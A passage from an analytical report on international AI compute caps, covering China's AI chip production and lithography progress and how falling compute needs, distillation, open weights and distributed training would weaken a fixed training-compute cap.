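Weak design explains only part of this gap. Huawei's previous chip, the 910C, had two processor dies (pieces of silicon) of about 665 square millimeters each, and TSMC reportedly made many of them. The 950's two dies are about 400 square millimeters each, probably because SMIC has trouble making large dies without defects. China also has other chip designers, including Biren, Baidu, Alibaba and Cambricon. Cambricon's chips are popular with ByteDance, according to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025).

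Software is a more serious weakness. Huawei sent engineers to help DeepSeek train its R2 model on Ascend chips, but they couldn't complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) found that developers used Western chips to train over 90 percent of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024.

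### Fabrication without EUV

SMIC has no EUV machines, so it makes AI chips with ASML's older immersion machines, which shine deep ultraviolet (DUV) light through a thin layer of water that helps focus it. These machines can print the features of a 28-nanometer chip in one exposure. To make a 7-nanometer chip, SMIC has to split each dense pattern into several sparser ones and print them one after another, a technique called multipatterning.

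The extra exposures take up machine time. A machine that can expose 1,000 wafers a day would finish only 250 if the layer needed four exposures. Each pattern also has to line up with the previous ones to within a few nanometers, and every additional step can introduce defects. If each extra step spoiled 3 percent of the remaining good chips, only 54 percent would be left after 20 extra steps.

Defects affect large chips most, because a bigger piece of silicon is more likely to contain one. Epoch AI gives an example in which 70 percent of phone processors measuring 137 square millimeters work. At the same defect density, only 12 percent of 800-square-millimeter dies would work. Blablová and Rahman cite reports that fewer than half of SMIC's 7-nanometer chips work, compared with 90 percent of TSMC's.

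A government can pay for this waste. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have capacity for 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometers or better in 2026, and thought 20,000 would be enough to make millions of Ascend dies. The lack of EUV therefore limits the quality of China's chips more than their number. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about half as many transistors into a given area as the one TSMC will use for Nvidia's Rubin chips, and Epoch AI expects a similar gap through 2030.

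SMIC still depends on ASML to keep its machines running. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in April 2026, would ban selling new machines to SMIC and four other Chinese companies and servicing the ones they already have, Tom's Hardware reports. It would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to adopt matching rules.

### High-bandwidth memory

China's tightest bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Before American controls took effect at the end of 2024, Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million foreign HBM stacks. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung delivered 7 million of them in the month between the controls' announcement and enforcement. A treaty that gave a month's notice before a cutoff would create the same opportunity to stockpile.

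Epoch AI expects China's stockpile of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to run out in 2026. China will then depend on smuggled memory and on its own producers, mainly CXMT. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, expects CXMT to devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2026, up from 5,000 a year earlier, and 100,000 by the end of 2028.

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei couldn't make a million Ascend chips in 2026 without more foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI now expects it to make 1.5 million. Half of these are a version of the Ascend 950 that uses slower, more ordinary memory, which China can make in quantity. Huawei designed this version to process the prompts that users send to a finished model, a task that depends less on memory speed. Estimates of what China can't do without a foreign part should allow for such redesigns.

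### Chinese immersion machines

In July 2026, Reuters reported that a state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, had begun producing immersion machines. Corporate records show that it shares an address with Yuliangsheng, a Huawei-linked company whose machine SMIC has been testing since 2025. TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) describes a plan to build about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. ASML delivered 131 immersion machines in 2025. Hartware's *China startet Serienfertigung eigener DUV-Lithographiesysteme* (2026) adds that some key parts still come from Japan and that nobody has published the new machines' speed or alignment accuracy.

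A month earlier, AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* had used two methods to estimate when Chinese lithography machines would enter large-scale commercial use. One starts from the date China began developing a technology and adds the time the global industry needed to develop it. The other uses the ASML machine most like China's current prototype and adds the years ASML took to get from that machine to large-scale commercial use.

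| Milestone | From the industry's history | From comparable ASML machines |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion machines good enough for 7-nanometer chips | 2032–2038 | 2033–2036 |
| EUV machines good enough for 5-nanometer chips | 2038–2044 | 2037–2039 |

The July news is weaker evidence against this forecast than it looks, although *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews.com, treated it as an embarrassment for the forecast. The forecast was about making 7-nanometer chips in volume, and it already included the possibility that Yuliangsheng would sell a 28-nanometer machine in 2027. Five machines of unknown quality fall short of that milestone, but they arrived about a year early.

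Both methods rest on the history of one company, ASML, which had to discover what would work. Chinese engineers can take apart its machines, hire its former staff and skip its dead ends. Analysts at the bank UBS expect high-volume Chinese production of immersion machines between 2028 and 2031. Some Chinese industry leaders have proposed that the country's new five-year plan, which runs to 2030, aim for stable production on a domestic 14-nanometer line and trial operation of a 7-nanometer line built entirely with Chinese equipment. AI Futures Project thinks that schedule would put large-scale use in the early 2030s.

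Orders from chipmakers are better evidence of progress than announcements. SMEE, China's oldest lithography company, claims that over 90 percent of the key components in its newest machines for printing chips are Chinese (DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026)). But SMEE built a prototype 90-nanometer machine in 2011 and has sold hardly any since.

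### EUV research

In October 2026, the Chinese startup Langdao Silex exhibited a prototype EUV light source in Shanghai but did not switch it on. The company claims the source produces more than 15 watts and expects commercialization to take three to five years. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* compares this output with the 250-watt sources that ASML introduced for commercial production in 2018 and 2019.

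The coating on a wafer needs a certain amount of light, so a weaker source takes longer to expose it. An exposure that takes 30 seconds with a 250-watt source would take over eight minutes with a 15-watt one. The real gap is probably larger, because ASML measures power after a mirror has collected the light, while Langdao seems to measure it where the light is produced, before any is lost in collection. ASML and its light-source supplier took about six years to raise power from 11 watts to between 125 and 150.

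A complete machine also needs stages that align the wafer and the pattern exactly, and extremely precise mirrors, because lenses absorb EUV light. Chipmakers also need suitable light-sensitive coatings, which Chinese companies have barely begun to develop. ASML has about 5,100 suppliers, and each of its EUV machines contains more than 100,000 components.

China reportedly has a full prototype as well. Reuters (2025) reported in December 2025 that a team of former ASML engineers had completed one in a Shenzhen laboratory early that year. It fills nearly an entire factory floor and contains parts from old ASML machines. People familiar with the project said it could generate EUV light but hadn't yet produced a working chip. Many articles repeated the story, including Semafor's *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025), but they relied on Reuters and don't confirm it independently.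 Claims in Chinese media that Huawei would begin trial EUV production in 2025 had never been confirmed either.

The Chinese government wants working chips from its extreme UV prototype by 2028, though people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. Modern Diplomacy's *Inside China's Secret Push to Build Its Own Extreme UV Chip Machine* identifies the precision optics as a major obstacle. Even a working chip would be an early step, since ASML's machines took 13 years to go from research to mass production.

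UBS doesn't expect Chinese EUV machines within a decade, and neither do the specialists Jo (2026) interviewed in South Korea for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suspects that China publicizes prototypes partly to persuade the United States that its controls are pointless. China could still build EUV machines sooner than forecast if AI systems greatly speed up research, a possibility that AI Futures Project calls a large source of uncertainty.

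### How much computing power Huawei can produce

Epoch AI combined these constraints in a model of Huawei's output, and the main results are below. The second row is calculated from Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese HBM will be enough for about 240,000 Ascend chips in 2026, each equal to about half an H100.

| Year and source of memory | Huawei's output, in H100-equivalents | Compared with Nvidia |
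|---|---|---|
| 2026, all sources | 880,000 | Under 4% |
| 2026, Chinese HBM only | About 120,000 | About 0.5% |
| 2028, Chinese HBM only | About 1 million | About 1% |
| 2028, with ten times as much smuggled HBM added | About 11 million | About 11% |
| 2030, optimistic growth in Chinese HBM | 12–18 million | 12–18% of Nvidia's 2028 output |

The model converts CXMT's expected wafer output into memory and then into chips, with a delay of five months. Epoch AI assumes Huawei gets 75 percent of CXMT's HBM in 2026, falling to 65 percent in 2028 as other Chinese designers compete for it. If those designers used their share as well as Huawei, China's total output from Chinese HBM in 2028 would be about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The figure for 2030 is a rougher calculation that assumes China's memory makers process 2 million wafers a month and use 30 percent of them for HBM.

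Memory becomes less of a constraint in this model. In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese producers can supply to Huawei, but in 2028 it has only 11 times as much. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from 2.7-fold to 9-fold. Huawei hopes to narrow that gap with LogicFolding, its method of stacking one layer of processor circuits on top of another. It plans to use LogicFolding in Ascend chips from 2030, while Nvidia expects to stack more advanced circuits in 2028.

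In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (Council on Foreign Relations, December 2025), McGuire reached similar percentages with a simpler method. He multiplied an assumed number of chips for each company by the chip speeds in its published roadmap. In his main case, Huawei makes 1 million chips in 2026 and 2 million in 2027, which comes to under 3 percent of Nvidia's computing power in the first year and 1 percent in the second. Doubling Huawei's production raises these shares to 4 and 2 percent.

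The two estimates agree, but this is only partly reassuring because both use the same roadmaps. McGuire's high case for 2025 was 800,000 chips, twice Huawei's reported target, and Epoch AI now thinks Huawei made about that many. Huawei's production is evidently easy to underestimate, but Nvidia's lead is so large that even an error of this size barely affects it.

### Matching Nvidia and having enough

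These percentages show how far China is from parity with Nvidia, but not when it could break a cap, because the cap doesn't rise with Nvidia's output. As calculated earlier, a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP takes 29,000 H100-equivalents, and one of 5 × 10^26 FLOP takes 145,000. At its 2026 rate, Huawei produces 29,000 in 12 days and 145,000 in two months.

The next table shows how many runs one year's output could complete in 100 days. The last column assumes that Ascend chips run at 20 percent of their peak speed in training, half the percentage assumed for Nvidia chips.

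| Cap | All of Huawei's 2026 output | Only chips with Chinese HBM | The same chips at half efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | About 3,000 | About 400 | About 200 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 30 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 6 | None (one would take 120 days) | None (one would take 240 days) |

Even in the most pessimistic column, there are enough chips for two training runs above 10^26 FLOP. By 2028, chips with Chinese HBM would be enough for six runs at the highest cap, or three at half efficiency. China may therefore have enough chips for a run at any cap in the table years before it reaches parity. Epoch AI thinks parity is unlikely by 2030.

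These chips may not be able to do the work soon. DeepSeek's trouble with R2 suggests that chips that are fast enough on paper may still fail in a large training run. Blablová and Rahman noted in 2025 that Huawei's own disclosed training runs had used only several thousand chips. Many companies also share each year's output, so a government would have to requisition chips from several of them. These obstacles are serious for a company in a hurry, but a determined government could probably overcome them within a few years.

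Parity also depends on Nvidia's output, which a treaty with production limits like those of Scher and colleagues would slow. If Nvidia kept producing 23 million H100-equivalents a year, its 2026 level, while Huawei stayed outside the treaty and followed the optimistic path, Huawei's output would be between half and four-fifths of Nvidia's in 2030.

The threat of a chip cutoff could still deter a state that already had enough chips for one forbidden run, because it might want millions more for its economy. Suppose that China could import 3 million H200s a year, an amount McGuire considered, each about as fast as an H100. Chips with Chinese HBM would make up 4 percent of its supply in 2026 and 25 percent in 2028. Both shares are below the 40 percent at which deterrence failed in the earlier example with a 50 percent chance of detection. With 15 million domestic H100-equivalents in 2030, the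 share would be 83 percent, and the threat would fail even if detection were certain. China might want many more imported chips by then, which would lower the share. On these numbers, the threat would remain effective for a few years, provided that China is importing chips.

### Whether controls speed up substitution

Critics of export controls argue that the controls push China to build the industry they are meant to hold back. Chipmaking equipment provides good evidence of this. The memory maker YMTC bought about half of its equipment from American suppliers before US restrictions in 2022, and it is now moving to factories with mostly Chinese tools. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei's spending on chipmaking equipment rose from almost nothing in 2022 to $7.3 billion in 2024.

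Controls also push customers toward Chinese suppliers, and those customers help the suppliers improve. A Chinese chip executive told the *Financial Times* in 2023 that no chipmaker had dared to use a domestic lithography machine in its factory. SMIC began testing one only after it lost access to ASML's better machines. Similarly, AI developers who can't get Nvidia chips use Huawei's instead and find faults in its software, which Huawei can then fix.

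McGuire replies that Huawei's small output shows the controls are working. He estimates that selling China 3 million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make on its own in any year before 2028 or 2029. Patel and colleagues calculated that Huawei could make over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 with enough HBM, but about 300,000 with domestic memory alone. China also began pursuing its own chipmaking tools before the controls, founding SMEE in 2002 to build lithography machines and making EUV a national goal in 2015.

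The two sides are partly describing different periods. Controls reduce the number of chips China has now and probably give it a more independent industry later. The immediate shortage matters more for a cap meant to last three or four years, but China's faster shift to domestic chips could outweigh it if the cap is meant to last decades.

It also matters which products a government withholds. A ban on finished chips sends customers to Huawei, while a ban on HBM and lithography machines limits what Huawei can sell them. McGuire thinks Huawei already can't meet demand, so more customers wouldn't let it make many more chips in the near term. This supports selling monitored chips to treaty members while continuing to restrict equipment. McGuire opposes selling H200s, but he was writing about ordinary exports, which come with no promise to obey a cap.

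### Other states

No other state seems close to an independent supply chain. The United States has the most complete set of companies, including Nvidia, Intel, Micron and the main equipment makers, but it needs ASML. Two American startups, xLight and Substrate, are working on other light sources for lithography, but neither has a commercial product. South Korea makes most of the world's HBM and has advanced factories, but these run on Dutch, American and Japanese machines. Ahn notes that the South Korean company Esol has also built an EUV light source and printed a pattern with it, but he says this means little for commercial production.

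A state that only wanted enough chips to break a cap could use immersion lithography machines instead of EUV ones. SMIC has shown that immersion machines can make useful AI chips, and few countries that can afford them, other than China, are restricted from buying them. The state would also need high-bandwidth memory, experienced engineers and probably a decade of work, so the danger to a short cap is remote. A treaty meant to last longer would have to track immersion machines as well as EUV ones.

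## How falling compute needs weaken a cap

Premise 5 can also fail if developers learn to get the same capability from much less compute, even with no new chip factories. Governments would adopt a cap because of what models can do, but the cap limits arithmetic operations, and developers get more capability from a given number of operations every year.

### How fast training methods improve

Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a given level of capability requires. If a developer needed 10^25 FLOP last year to reach some test score and needs 2 × 10^24 this year, efficiency has risen fivefold. The term includes gains from better training data as well as from better algorithms.

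*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) argued for tracking algorithmic progress separately from hardware improvements. Early figures came from image recognition. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites a finding that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image classifier from 2012, fell by 97.7 percent in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. Efficiency has improved faster for language models, but estimates of how much faster vary enormously.

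In 2024, Anson Ho and others estimated that the compute needed for the main training run of a language model of given quality had fallen about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. A year later, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at sixfold. They placed 179 models on a single capability scale, using their scores on 38 tests, and related a model's capability C to its training compute F:

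C = k log F + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the methods. To estimate k, Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same methods, and got 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To keep C constant, log F must therefore fall by 0.297/0.168, or 1.77, each year, which means F falls by a factor of e^1.77, or about six.

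The weak point is k, because it rests on only twelve models from three families. The central estimate is fourfold for one family and twentyfold for another, and the full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold. The fall that Mertens and colleagues found is equivalent to about fivefold a year, which gives some support to the middle of the range.

Aaron Scher, first author of the treaty draft with the 10^24 FLOP cap, used a simpler method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). For each of several score levels, he tracked the least compute anyone had yet used to reach it and measured how fast this minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median decline was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was nearly 60-fold.

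Estimates for individual score levels ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold, a spread that gives little reason for confidence in them. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic suspected that a few wastefully trained models, such as Grok 3, had inflated the results. When Scher reran the analysis without two of them, the average dropped to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. His best guess, allowing for other evidence, is 20-fold, with an 80 percent interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

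The critic and Scher then each predicted how much compute it would take by September 2026 to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a 2025 model trained with about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The critic predicted 3 × 10^23 FLOP and Scher 1.9 × 10^23. The original run used almost four times as much compute as Scher's proposed cap would allow, but either of the smaller predicted runs would be well under the cap.

These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Scher's measures how fast others catch up with a capability that somebody already has. Latecomers know that it's possible and can learn from the outputs of stronger models. Ho and colleagues tried to leave out models trained on such outputs, and the 2024 estimate covered only the main training run, without later tuning. Developers may also increasingly tune models to popular tests, which would make progress look faster than it is. Epoch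 AI's later review of the evidence, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50 times.

### What this does to a fixed cap

A 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 29,000 H100s today. The table shows how many H100s a run of the same length would later need to reach the same capability.

| Yearly improvement | After one year | After two years | After three years | Time until 16 H100s are enough |
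|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 9,700 | 3,200 | 1,070 | 6.8 years |
| 6-fold | 4,800 | 810 | 130 | 4.2 years |
| 10-fold | 2,900 | 290 | 29 | 3.3 years |
| 20-fold | 1,450 | 73 | 4 | 2.5 years |

Scher and colleagues would limit an unmonitored site to 16 H100s. Models trained with 10^26 FLOP already exist, so the faster catch-up rates may well apply to them. Even if the compute needed fell only 6-fold a year, the rental cost of training such a model would drop from $140 million to about $650,000 in three years, before counting any improvement in chips.

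As compute needs fall, more actors can reach a given capability. By the rough count earlier in this report, a few dozen firms in perhaps ten states could carry out a run of 10^26 FLOP, while thousands of firms in most states could manage 10^24. Once methods improve 100-fold, a capability that needed the larger run needs only the smaller one. That takes 4.2 years if methods improve 3-fold a year, 2.6 years at 6-fold and 1.5 years at 20-fold.

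A fixed cap can still delay AI progress if governments set it well below the frontier. If a capability now takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP and the cap is 10^24, nobody could legally reproduce it from scratch until methods had improved 500-fold. That would take 5.7 years if methods improve 3-fold a year, 3.5 years at 6-fold and 2.1 years at 20-fold. After that, legal training would keep producing stronger models. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods alone add about 0.3 units a year to the capability available from fixed compute, while methods and compute together have raised the actual frontier by 0.55 a year. On their scale, GPT-5 is 1.05 units above the original GPT-4. A gain that size would take 3.5 years under a fixed cap and 1.9 years without one. The cap would therefore roughly halve the pace of progress, though the 0.3 estimate has a range of 0.1 to 0.5.

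A cap might also slow the improvement in methods. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* describes a review that found the largest past advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Some methods help more at larger scales. In one set of experiments that Epoch AI recounts, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6 times as efficient as an older design in runs of 10^15 FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Developers held at a fixed scale would no longer get these extra gains. But those experiments were tiny, and better data seems to account for much of the recent progress. Epoch AI also notes that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

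### Why the leaders gain too

AI development can stay concentrated even as training gets cheaper. Pilz and colleagues distinguish an access effect, by which a given level of performance costs less each year, from a performance effect, by which a given budget buys better performance. If a large AI company, a medium-sized firm and an individual all keep their budgets constant while efficiency rises, the large company reaches a dangerous capability first, the medium-sized firm later and the individual last. By the time the other two reach it, the large company is well ahead of them.

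In practice, the leaders have also increased their spending faster than others and kept more of their discoveries secret. Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing the largest spenders can address the most severe risks, at least for a time. The leaders could use that time to build defenses, for example by finding software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Defending against biological weapons might be much harder.

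This is a good argument for regulating a few large companies, but a weaker one for a cap. The performance effect keeps the leaders ahead only because they can use more compute than anyone else. Suppose a leader can train with 10^26 FLOP and a follower with 10^24. If compute needs fall 6-fold a year, the follower reaches the leader's present level in 2.6 years, but by then the leader has moved just as far ahead again. If a cap holds both to 10^24, the leader keeps its better methods and data, and more chips for running models, but loses its advantage in training compute.

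Pilz and colleagues describe a similar result for tasks with a performance ceiling, such as reading handwritten digits. The leaders have little left to gain, so everyone else catches up. A low legal cap on training compute would have much the same effect, although the performance ceiling would rise as methods improved. A cap of 5 × 10^26 FLOP leaves the leaders more of their advantage, because few others can afford to train up to it.

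### Using more compute after training

A cap on training compute doesn't limit the compute that a finished model uses to answer questions. Reasoning models, which work through many intermediate steps before answering, use more of this compute to produce better answers. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 50 on a widely used index of AI capability with reasoning and 41 without it. According to an estimate that Epoch AI lists, early reasoning models brought roughly the same gain on science and math tests as ten times more training compute would have.

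Two of Alibaba's models show how compute used to run a model can substitute for compute used to train it. Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed Qwen2.5-72B, released 7.5 months earlier, with about a tenth of the training compute. But it took more compute to run because it wrote much longer answers.

Heavier use of finished models therefore weakens the cap but not the chokepoint. A state that wanted to run millions of copies of a reasoning model would still need many chips, and suppliers could refuse to sell them. Chip controls would do little to stop tasks that need little compute, though. Scher cites a study in which language models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 per attack.

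### Building on stronger models

Distillation weakens both the cap and the chokepoint, because training on a stronger model's outputs takes fewer operations and fewer chips. DistilBERT, an early and very small example, kept 97 percent of the original model's capabilities with 3 percent of its training compute. At that ratio, a developer could copy most of the capabilities of a 10^25 FLOP model with 3 × 10^23 FLOP, though the saving may not be the same for today's much larger models. Published figures for training compute usually count only the student model, so they make developers who use distillation look more efficient than they are.

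A cap that stopped developers from building stronger teacher models would limit what distillation could achieve. Companies can also refuse service to customers they suspect of copying their models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* argues that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and that releasing them openly would increase the danger. Anthropic has an obvious commercial reason to oppose copying, but its point about safeguards is plausible, since a developer that wants a model's abilities doesn't need to copy its refusals.

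A developer who starts from released weights needs compute only for further tuning. Scher thinks that, for most of the models he studied, such tuning took less than 10 percent as much compute as the main training run. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, 10 percent would be about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, half of his proposed cap. If the treaty counted only new operations, a developer could put the model through another full round of tuning and stay within the cap. The startup Prime Intellect made INTELLECT-2 in a similar way, using more than 800 networked machines to further train a 32-billion-parameter model released by Alibaba in reasoning.

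Releasing models for download also weakens both the cap and the chokepoint, because a user needs far fewer chips to run a model than its developer needed to train it. A treaty could forbid new releases but could not recall models that people have already downloaded.

### Spreading a run over many sites

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two practices that policy debates often confuse: distributed training, in which a developer links several clusters of chips, and decentralized training, in which a community of contributors pools its own hardware.

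Ordinary training combines the work of all the chips after every step, which requires very fast connections. The DiLoCo method lets each site take up to 500 steps on its own before the sites combine their results. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google used a newer version to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions. The sites needed only 2 to 5 gigabits a second, roughly what existing links between data centers can provide. In tests on Google's Gemma 4 models, the method averaged 64.1 percent, compared with 64.4 percent for conventional training.

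Much larger runs seem possible. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes one that draws 10 gigawatts across a dozen sites. Scher and Thiergart imagine a state trying to hide a run by dividing 100,000 H100s among 20 data centers. They think a government intent on breaking an agreement could easily pay, say, 30 percent more for the run.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) found that the largest training runs over the public internet had used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest frontier models. Their compute had been growing 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold at the frontier. At those rates they would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that these projects can gather enough chips to catch up this decade.

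For a fixed cap, how close distributed training runs come to the cap matters more than how close they come to the frontier. Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes Covenant 72B, a model with 72 billion parameters that about 20 participants trained over the internet on 1.1 trillion tokens. Training took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly half of the 10^24 cap and almost 50 times the level at which Scher and colleagues would require approval. Each participant used eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. If a B200 is worth about 2.5 H100s, that is 20 H100-equivalents, just over the treaty's limit for an unmonitored site. With six chips each, they would have been under the limit, and seven more participants would have replaced the missing chips. The model resembles a good one from 2023 or 2024, so it isn't dangerous in itself, but better methods would let a similar network train something stronger.

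Larger networks are also conceivable. At its peak, Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, had enough computing power to perform 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days.

Spreading a training run across more sites doesn't reduce the operations or chips it needs, so a forbidden run remains forbidden and the chip chokepoint still works against large runs. Going from one site to eight wastes about a third of the compute, and Epoch AI roughly extrapolates that using 10,000 sites would bring a sixfold increase in the FLOP required.

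Detection suffers much more. Satellites that look for huge buildings would miss the small sites, and a developer could rent from several cloud companies while staying below each one's reporting threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares this tactic to how money launderers split up their deposits, and warns that frontier runs could become physically undetectable within a decade if distributed training keeps scaling. Inspectors would then have to rely more on chip registers. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would need registers that cover clusters as small as six or eight chips.

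### What a treaty could do about it

One remedy is to count everything that went into a model, including the compute behind any weights it started from and any stronger model it learned from. Further training of gpt-oss-120B would then start at 5 × 10^24 FLOP, already over a 10^24 cap. This would close the loophole for released weights, but it would forbid a hospital from adapting the model to its own records. Distillation would be harder to police, because it is often impossible to tell from public information whether a developer used another model's outputs. The count would still leave out the compute used to run the finished model, which governments could limit only by limiting chips.

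Scher and colleagues would go further and restrict research into better training methods, as well as research that could defeat verification. They would enforce these restrictions through legal bans, interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers. They acknowledge that their agreement as a whole would forgo useful AI, create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse and risk leaking sensitive information. Concentrated chip supply does little to help enforce limits on research, since researchers can take their ideas across borders. It would help indirectly if major advances need large experiments, because the operators of monitored data centers could refuse to run them.

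AI systems that do research themselves could undo much of this. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a feedback loop in which AI improves AI software so fast that limits on hardware stop mattering. Epoch AI's review leans against such an explosion, because a shortage of compute would probably slow the loop. It still gives about a 15 percent chance that automated research would improve efficiency 100,000-fold in a year. A training run of 10^24 FLOP would then match one that needs 10^29 FLOP today.

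The most direct response is to lower the cap as methods improve. If the compute needed for a given capability falls 6-fold a year, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to 4.6 × 10^21 after three years to hold capability steady, and 16 H100s could perform that much computation in about eight days. *Is a pause enforceable?*, a post introducing Koopmanschap and Barten's paper, suggests that every such policy may have a breakdown point, below which training runs are too small to police. A cap that started at 5 × 10^26 FLOP would still be 2.3 × 10^24 after three years, enough to occupy 670 H100s for 100 days. It would stay enforceable for longer, but it would allow much more capable models from the start.

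Scher and colleagues would let the parties change the thresholds after the treaty took effect. But the executive council they propose would act by consensus, so either the United States or China could block a reduction. A schedule of reductions fixed in advance would avoid that, though negotiators would have to guess how fast methods would improve. If they planned for 3-fold a year and methods improved 6-fold, the cap would be eight times too high after three years.
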